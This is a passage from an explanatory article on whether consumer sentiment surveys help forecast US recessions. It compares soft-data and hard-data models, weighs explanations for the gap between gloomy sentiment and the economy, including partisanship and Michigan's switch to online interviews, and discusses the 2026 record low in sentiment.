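The combined model beat the hard model at every horizon. For the next few months, the gain came mostly from the Michigan survey and nearly vanished without it. Household surveys did better here than in older studies of consumer spending, which mostly found that sentiment added little. Those studies addressed a different question, however. Sentiment may add little to forecasts of spending in an ordinary quarter and still help identify the start of a recession.

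Much of the benefit of soft data seems to come from their earlier publication. When the researchers gave the models the hard data that would be published one month later, the gain from adding soft data shrank from 0.08 to less than 0.01 at six months, and from 0.16 to 0.03 at one month. They conclude that soft data also contain information of their own. The figures are consistent with that, at least at short horizons, but most of the information from the surveys was also in the official statistics a few weeks later. Having it those few weeks earlier is still useful at the start of a recession.

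The combined model responded very differently to similar gloom in 2007 and 2022. Its estimates of the chance of a recession within six months are below, with those of the separate models.

| Date | Soft data | Hard data | Both | Recession followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 70% | 5% | 27% | No |
| September 2007 | 25% | 21% | 88% | Yes |
| December 2007 | 66% | 22% | 96% | Yes |
| July 2022 | 61% | Near 0% | 13% | No |

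In 2022 the soft model signaled a higher recession risk than it had in September 2007, but the hard data did not support this signal and the combined estimate stayed low. By contrast, housing and the yield curve were already pointing to trouble in the late summer of 2007. The researchers interpret this to mean that hard data show which periods of pessimism to take seriously.

The idea is sensible, and a person could apply it without a model. But the 88% estimate for September 2007 is suspiciously good. If the two sources were independent, chances of 25% and 21% would combine to about 35%, given how often recessions occur. The combined model is fitted separately and can weigh the data differently, so 88% isn't a mistake, but the model has performed this well in only one recession. In the 2001 recession its estimate peaked at 38%, and only in October, a month before the recession ended. No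 recession followed its 47% estimate in April 2025, which was that high partly because the yield curve, then giving a false alarm of its own, had begun to agree with the surveys.

### Why people were gloomier than the statistics

In mid-2022 commentators began to call the gap between the public mood and the economy a "vibecession". Michigan's sentiment index had fallen to 50.0 that June, then a record low, while unemployment was below 4%. Economists have offered four main explanations for the gap, which matter for forecasting. If the gap comes from a faulty survey, the survey needs improving, but if it comes from real hardship, sentiment measures something other than the risk of recession.

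The simplest explanation is that shoppers notice how much things cost, while economists usually watch inflation, the rate at which prices rise. If prices rise by 9% one year and 3% the next, inflation has fallen by two-thirds, but a $100 basket now costs about $112. Michigan's interviews support this explanation. *Preliminary Results for November 2026* (Hsu 2026) reports that 57% of people mentioned, without being asked, that high prices were eroding their living standards. Both of the index's record lows, in June 2022 and May 2026, came after fuel prices jumped. The Cleveland Fed's finding that inflation stopped explaining business sentiment after 2021 doesn't contradict this, because it comes from a test of the rate of inflation, not the level of prices.

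Borrowing costs are another possible explanation. Official price indexes leave out interest on mortgages, car loans and credit cards. In 2024 Marijn Bolhuis, Lawrence Summers and two co-authors built a measure of inflation that included borrowing costs, and found that it could account for almost three-quarters of the gap in US consumer sentiment in 2023. The Beige Book's greater sensitivity to interest rates after 2021 is similar evidence from businesses. This explanation works less well for later years. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 1.75 points between September 2024 and December 2025, and a few months later sentiment was at a record low.

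### Party politics and the move online

Partisanship clearly affects answers to sentiment surveys. In Marketplace (2025), the economist Hector Sandoval calls it "some kind of contamination" that has made sentiment noisier. He says sentiment "worked perfectly" as a predictor of spending before the pandemic, which is much too generous given the older studies.

*Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026) shows the size of the effect by giving the readings by party at the two record lows. All these figures come from online interviews, including experimental ones that Michigan ran alongside its official telephone survey until 2024.

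| | June 2022, Democratic president | May 2026, Republican president |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62.8 | 32.8 |
| Independents | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Republicans | 31.3 | 84.6 |
| Everyone | 46.3 | 44.8 |

When the presidency changed parties, Republicans' and Democrats' sentiment readings switched places, while independents' readings stayed almost identical. Hsu argues that the national index follows independents closely, so it still measures changes in the general mood. This is strong evidence that partisans aren't responsible for the low level. Partisanship also can't explain why sentiment fell among both parties in 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment falls to four-month low* (2026) reports that between January and September it fell by 20% among Republicans and 13% among Democrats.

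Changes in party affiliation can also distort the party figures. When Michigan interviews people again after six and twelve months, about one in five names a different affiliation. If Republicans who become unhappy with the economy start calling themselves independents, average sentiment among Republicans will rise even though nobody's mood has improved.

The last explanation is a change in the survey. Between April and July 2024, Michigan switched from telephone to online interviews, with a sample drawn from postal addresses (University of Michigan, 2024). The economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated that the switch lowered the index by 8.9 points, according to Morning Consult, a polling company that publishes a rival index. In Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024), Tedeschi points out that other consumer surveys had no such drop.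 People may be more willing to complain to a website than to an interviewer.

This is a serious problem for a rule based on ten-point falls, because a change in how the questions were asked could alone have produced nearly all of the fall that triggered the warning.

Estimates of the effect vary widely. In June 2022 Michigan's experimental online index was 3.7 points below its telephone index, but the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) concludes that the Michigan index is now 25 to 30 points too low. It compares the index with the Conference Board's and four daily measures, and treats any lasting gap peculiar to Michigan as error. On that estimate the true reading for May 2026 would be between 70 and 75, only slightly worse than usual.

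The higher estimate probably includes more than the effect of online interviews. Most of the measures that the Chicago Fed used for comparison also come from online surveys, and its economists doubt that online interviewing alone explains the gap. They suspect that it interacts with the questions, since Michigan's focus less on jobs, which were plentiful, than the Conference Board's do. The estimate also counts any difference between Michigan and the other measures as Michigan's error, though Michigan may have been the only survey that picked up how much people minded the cost of living.

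The online effect, whatever its size, began in 2024, so it can't have started a gap that opened two years earlier. It has mainly made the later readings hard to compare with the earlier ones.

In the same Chicago Fed study, the correlation between the Michigan index and consumer spending growth, measured over ten-year windows, averaged 0.69 before 2020 and is now close to zero. The correlation for the Conference Board index fell from 0.60 to about 0.35. Every recent ten-year window includes the pandemic, when spending collapsed and rebounded because shops closed and reopened, so some of the fall should reverse once those months drop out. But the correlation was already declining before 2020.

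Of the four explanations, prices have the best evidence and cover the whole period. If they are the main cause, sentiment's good record before earlier recessions may be partly due to the oil shocks of the 1970s and 1990, when a jump in the cost of living and a recession came close together. A jump in prices without a recession would then produce the same gloom and a false alarm.

### The record low of 2026

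A war with Iran began in late February 2026 and disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Michigan's index fell for three months in a row to 44.8 in May, its lowest reading ever, compared with an average of 78 over the previous 20 years. The Fiscal Times' *Consumer Sentiment Crashes to Record Low as Gas Prices Soar* (2026) notes that this was lower than in the recessions of the early 1980s and of 2008–09, although share prices were at record highs and the labour market was holding up. The University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (2026) reports that petrol cost over 50% more than before the war and that sentiment fell fastest among people on lower incomes and without degrees.

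Consumer sentiment stayed low through the autumn. ABC News' *Consumer sentiment nears all-time low ahead of midterms* (2026) gives the October reading as 48.0, the second-lowest final figure in the survey's history. Other economic data were mixed. Output had grown in the second quarter and consumer spending rose by 0.9% in August, but employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, down from 162,000 the month before.

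Sentiment then rose to 51.5 in November and 55.7 in early December, when economists had expected 53.0, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). Politics may account for some of the rise. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) shows that Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents after the November midterm elections.

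The NBER usually announces recessions after a delay, so one could have begun in the second half of 2026 without having been announced yet. Michigan's index fell about 12 points between February and May 2026, enough for a new warning if the ten-point rule is applied to overall sentiment. Blanchflower and Bryson allow up to 18 months for a recession to begin, so that warning would not expire until November 2027.
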